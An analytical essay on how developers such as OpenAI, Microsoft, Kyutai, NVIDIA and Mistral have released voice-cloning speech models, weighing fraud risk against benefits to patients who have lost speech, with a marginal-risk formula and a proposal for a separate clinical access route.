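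Microsoft was less cautious with VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model that can generate a 90-minute conversation among four speakers. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company released it openly on August 25, 2025, and removed the code 11 days later after finding that people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft did not describe these uses or say how often they occurred. The VibeVoice page still links to the model's weights, and people who had already copied the code could keep it. In December Microsoft released a smaller real-time model and then added voices it had chosen, including 11 in English.

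### OpenAI: from Voice Engine to custom voices

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that can clone a voice from only 15 seconds of speech. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the company announced a preview for a small group of partners. It said it was being cautious about a wider release because people could misuse synthetic voices, and that the risks were a particular concern in an election year.

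OpenAI required its partners to obtain the original speaker's explicit and informed consent and to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. Partners could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model. One partner, HeyGen, translated videos while keeping the speaker's voice. Another, Livox, makes a communication app for people who cannot speak.

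The medical partner was Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island. Its doctors used a video made for a school project to recreate the voice of Lexi Bogan, a young woman who had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI approached two of the doctors, Rohaid Ali and Fatima Mirza, because they had used ChatGPT to simplify medical consent forms. Ali said that millions of people with strokes, throat cancer or neurodegenerative diseases could benefit. Mirza acknowledged the risks but said that "we can't forget about the patient and the social good". OpenAI chose both the partner and the case it publicised, so Bogan's experience shows that cloning can restore a voice but not how often it would succeed.

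OpenAI could profit from Voice Engine without offering cloning to the public, because the model already produced the preset voices in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's text-to-speech service for developers. OpenAI therefore had less to lose from caution than a company whose main product was voice cloning.

When OpenAI released GPT‑4o's speech later in 2024, it allowed only preset voices. OpenAI said the risks of fraud and false information were very similar to those of Voice Engine. It also used Voice Engine to test GPT‑4o, turning written questions into speech in a range of voices and accents. A cloning model can thus help safety research even if the public has no access to it.

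In December 2025 OpenAI offered more businesses custom voices, which copy the voice in a recording. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) presents them as a way for companies to speak to customers in a "unique brand voice". Salama says OpenAI limits them to eligible customers to ensure safe use, but does not explain what had changed since 2024 or mention patients. Salama also reports that new models follow the original sample more faithfully, so the copies improved as more customers gained access.

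In 2024, OpenAI said that any broad release should include a check that the speaker was knowingly adding their voice and a no-go list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. Its current instructions require a consent recording, which serves as that check, but do not mention a no-go list. Vetting each customer may make such a list less necessary.

The wider access mainly helps businesses, because the spoken consent phrase is a barrier for patients like Bogan.

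### Open releases in 2025 and 2026

The French laboratory Kyutai has moved towards openness in steps. In 2024 it trained its Moshi model to speak in only one voice, to avoid impersonation. In July 2025 it released a text-to-speech model that copies a voice from a 10-second sample, but withheld the component that turns a recording into a voice embedding. Kyutai said it did this to ensure that people's voices were cloned only with consent. Users had to choose from a library of voices, to which volunteers could add their own.

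In January 2026, Kyutai released a much smaller model that runs in real time on an ordinary processor. Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* says that people who run the model on their own computers can clone the voice in any audio sample. Its documentation, *Pocket TTS*, confirms that the model can turn a recording into a voice embedding, the step Kyutai had kept private six months earlier.

In the same month, other developers released cloning models, including Alibaba's Qwen3‑TTS and NVIDIA's full-duplex PersonaPlex. In *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, Willison quotes the Qwen3‑TTS developers' claim that their model can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. By then, a developer who withheld a cloning feature could no longer expect that to stop criminals from cloning voices.

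NVIDIA says it built PersonaPlex to improve conversation. In *NVIDIA PersonaPlex*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues say that developers previously had to choose between a system with a customisable voice and one that conversed naturally. In one demonstration, the model plays a bank employee who verifies a customer's identity after the bank has declined a $1,200 payment. Both banks and fraudsters could use such a role. The paper does not discuss misuse.

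On the model's download page, Roy and colleagues ask users to share their contact details and accept a licence. They leave it to the developers who use the model to address "unforeseen product misuse". The page has shown 352,704 downloads in one month, although one user can download the model many times.

Arata and Kurihara were more open about the dangers when they released their model in April 2026. They warned that it could be used for fraud and disinformation, and urged anyone building a product with it to consider watermarks, consent checks and limits on deployment. They published the weights so that other researchers could reproduce and extend their work. Their advice may influence a responsible company, but they can't enforce it.

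Mistral took a middle course with Voxtral TTS in March 2026. The published weights come with 20 preset voices, and *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* refers users who want another voice to the company's hosted service. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports that customisation is available only there. Mistral's page does not present this restriction as a protection against misuse. The restriction also makes commercial sense, because businesses pay to use the hosted service and *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) promotes easy voice adaptation to them.

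A company may also apply different rules to its website and its published models. When Consumer Reports tested Resemble AI's hosted service in 2025, the company required audio recorded in real time. That consent check does not apply to Chatterbox, Resemble AI's open cloning model, which NVIDIA used to produce training data for PersonaPlex.

### Five levels of access

These decisions range from no release at all to weights that anyone can download:

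| Access | Example | Who gains | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | VALL‑E 2 | researchers who read the published method | staff with access, or a team able to rebuild the model |
| Preset voices | GPT‑4o | people who want a spoken conversation, including blind users | callers who play a role, such as a bank employee |
| Vetted customers with consent | Voice Engine preview, OpenAI's custom voices | businesses, and patients of a partner hospital | a dishonest customer, or one who submits a fake consent recording |
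| Anyone who ticks a box | four services that Consumer Reports tested in 2025 | individuals and small businesses, including patients who can't read a phrase aloud | anyone willing to lie |
| Open weights | PersonaPlex, Pocket TTS | researchers, developers working in neglected languages, and hospitals that want to keep recordings on their own computers | anyone able to run the model |

Preset voices serve most users. Cloning helps a few people a great deal, such as patients, and is of some use to businesses and performers. Each time developers widen access to cloning, they also admit more people whom nobody has checked. For example, a patient with severe speech problems can tick a box more easily than speak a consent phrase, but an impersonator can tick it just as easily.

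The last step is also the hardest to reverse. Mistral deprecated *Voxtral TTS* on October 31, 2026, and recommends a newer model, but existing copies will keep working.

A developer who is unsure about the risks has a reason to start with restricted access and relax it later, as OpenAI did. Waiting is most useful if the developer learns from it and shares the findings. OpenAI said in 2024 that small-scale tests would help it decide on a wider release, but Salama's announcement includes no findings from them.

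### The marginal-risk argument

The main argument for releasing another cloning model is that criminals already have several. On this view, a developer should count only the additional fraud that the new release would cause. The net benefit is:

*N* · *b* − *m* · *L*

The benefit of a release exceeds the harm if *m* is smaller than *N* · *b* / *L*, where *N* is the number of people who gain from the release, *b* is the average gain per person, *L* is the total loss from voice fraud, and *m* is the share of that loss that the release would add.

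ElevenLabs' programme for patients illustrates the calculation. The company has provided about 7,000 free voices and values each at $1,000, so *N* · *b* is $7 million. *L* is much less certain. If *L* is $45 million, the high estimate from the FBI's 2025 figures when investment fraud is excluded, the programme is worthwhile as long as it increases losses by less than 16 per cent. If *L* is $893 million, the FBI's total for all AI-related crime, the limit is 0.8 per cent.

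These figures are rough. The $1,000 is the company's own valuation, and a patient might value the voice far more. ElevenLabs provided the voices over more than one year, while the FBI's loss figures cover a single year and only crimes that victims reported. But the example shows that the answer can change completely within the range of plausible values for *L*.

People other than patients can also benefit. If 350,000 people each gained $20 from using a model in a game or a customer-service system, *N* · *b* would again be $7 million. A developer can therefore justify a release by its small benefits to many ordinary users, even if its publicity focuses on a few patients.

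No one has measured how much additional misuse results from releasing a voice model. Investigators would have to identify the model that produced the voice in each fraud, which is difficult because many victims have no recording. They would also have to estimate how many of those frauds would have failed or never happened without that model. A criminal who used PersonaPlex might otherwise have used another model or played the role themselves. Microsoft found misuse of VibeVoice within days, but that finding doesn't show how much of the misuse would have happened without VibeVoice.

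Even if *m* is small for each release, the total across many releases can be large. Twenty models that each add 1 per cent to losses would together add about 20 per cent, though each developer could truthfully say that their own contribution was minor.

Adding the individual shares can also underestimate the harm. Suppose $20 million of fraud each year requires an open cloning model, and criminals can choose from ten equally good ones. Removing any one model would prevent no fraud, so *m* is zero for each, although removing all ten would prevent the whole $20 million. The first model released added all of this harm, but withdrawing it after the other nine were released would not undo any of it.

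The marginal-risk argument is reasonable for one developer deciding about one model, but it can't show that open release in general is harmless. Governments and companies that host many models need to consider the combined effect.

The same reasoning reduces the estimated benefits. If criminals can easily use another model, so can many patients and businesses. Suppose 1,000 patients used a new service and valued it at $1,000 each, but 900 of them could have obtained an equally good voice elsewhere. The release would add $100,000 in benefits, not $1 million. To treat harms and benefits alike, *N* should include only people who would otherwise have gone without, or *b* should be only the improvement over what they already had.

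Open models can also help defenders. Detectors do worst on unfamiliar generators, and a published model gives detector developers as many training examples as they need. This could make *m* smaller, or even negative if better detection prevented more fraud than the model enabled. Better detection would do little for a parent who answers the phone at home without a detector.

### Quality, victims and delay

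One objection to the marginal-risk argument is that cloning models differ in quality and ease of use. When Kyutai compared its 2025 model with six other text-to-speech systems, the similarity scores for English ranged from 34.6 to 82.5, where 100 is a perfect match. A release that is better or easier to use than existing models could therefore make new kinds of fraud possible or let less skilled people commit fraud.

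Speed also affects the risk of misuse. Arata and Kurihara's model takes between 0.8 and 2 seconds to generate each second of speech, and they recommend it for work that does not have to happen in real time, such as audiobooks. PersonaPlex can answer a caller immediately, so it is likely to add more to fraud that depends on live conversation. Either model could produce a short clip in advance.

It is less clear how much fraud depends on the best models. A closer voice match or better timing might have added little to the fake kidnapping of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter, which needed only a few seconds of crying. These improvements could matter more when an employee questions a supposed chief executive for several minutes. A developer should therefore estimate *m* separately for each kind of fraud its model makes easier.

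Another objection is that the formula combines gains and losses that fall on different people. Suppose that a release gives 100,000 users a benefit of $50 each and causes 200 additional victims to lose $5,400 each, the amount that Del Mastro lost. The benefits are $5 million and the losses $1.08 million, so the formula favours release. But the victims never agreed to the risk and may get nothing in return. The calculation also omits emotional harm, such as the distress of believing for five hours that a cartel is holding your daughter.

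In this example, users could compensate every victim by paying about $11 each and still be much better off. But nobody requires them to, and it would be hard to work out which victims to pay. A hosted service could at least use some of its revenue to contribute to a fund or pay for better checks. The developer of a free open-weight model receives no payment from users and usually doesn't know who they are.

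Telephones and bank transfers also expose some people to fraud while benefiting others, so an unequal distribution of harm isn't enough to rule out a release. It does strengthen the case for making developers pay for precautions. If Microsoft or OpenAI had released its model, most of the fraud losses and patient benefits would have fallen outside the company, so the best choice for the company may not be the best choice overall.

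Delaying access to voice cloning also harms people who need it. About 21 months passed between OpenAI's preview of Voice Engine and its announcement of wider access to custom voices. Some people with motor neurone disease would have lost their speech or died in that time. A company that counts only the fraud it prevents by waiting will underestimate the harm caused by waiting.

The harm from one company's delay depends on the alternatives. Jules Rodriguez, an American with ALS, heard an ElevenLabs clone of his earlier voice in June 2024, less than three months after OpenAI's preview. OpenAI's delay did little harm to patients who could use ElevenLabs, but the harm would have been much greater if every developer had also waited.

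Patients can also reduce the harm of a delay by recording themselves while they still speak clearly, even if no suitable service exists yet. A doctor who recommends this soon after diagnosis may help the patient more than a developer who releases a model early. But a recording does not give the patient a voice during the wait, and people with a short life expectancy may die before a service is available.

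### A separate route for patients

A developer could give patients access to cloning without offering it to everyone. The Lifespan pilot worked this way, and so does the ElevenLabs programme that Barry and El-Wahsh describe. The marginal-risk argument is strongest here, since an impersonator has little reason to deceive a clinic while tick-box services and open models are available.

The route would need a different consent check. A speech pathologist could vouch for the patient and witness consent given by typing or eye movement. If each check took half an hour and cost $50, checking 7,000 patients would cost $350,000, or 5 per cent of the value ElevenLabs puts on their voices.

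Approval would also have to be quick, because a month-long process would be useless to many patients awaiting surgery, such as those Dange and colleagues recorded. A clinic could record everyone immediately and decide about cloning later. The approval process would also need to serve patients who never see a specialist, perhaps by letting a nurse or family doctor do the check by video call.

Clinics would need rules on children too. OpenAI and ElevenLabs restrict children's voices, but a child can lose the ability to speak through illness or injury. A medical exception could require consent from a parent and, where possible, the child, and let the family replace the voice as the child grows up.

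The developer could limit the clone to text-to-speech by default, which would meet most patients' needs and make a stolen account less useful for automated calls. Patients who wanted help composing replies could ask for it separately.

A hosted medical service would not replace open models entirely. The Bengaluru hospital used an open model, and a clinic elsewhere may need one because no company supports its patients' language or because it can't send recordings abroad. A developer could give such clinics the weights under a contract that forbids sharing them. This is riskier than a hosted service, since a single leak would make the model available to everyone, but less risky than publishing the weights.

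If patients had a reliable way to get voice cloning, developers could no longer cite them to justify giving everyone access. The case for wider access would then depend on its value to businesses, performers, researchers and other users. Until patients widely have that option, stricter rules for everyone would also shut out some of the people with the most to gain.
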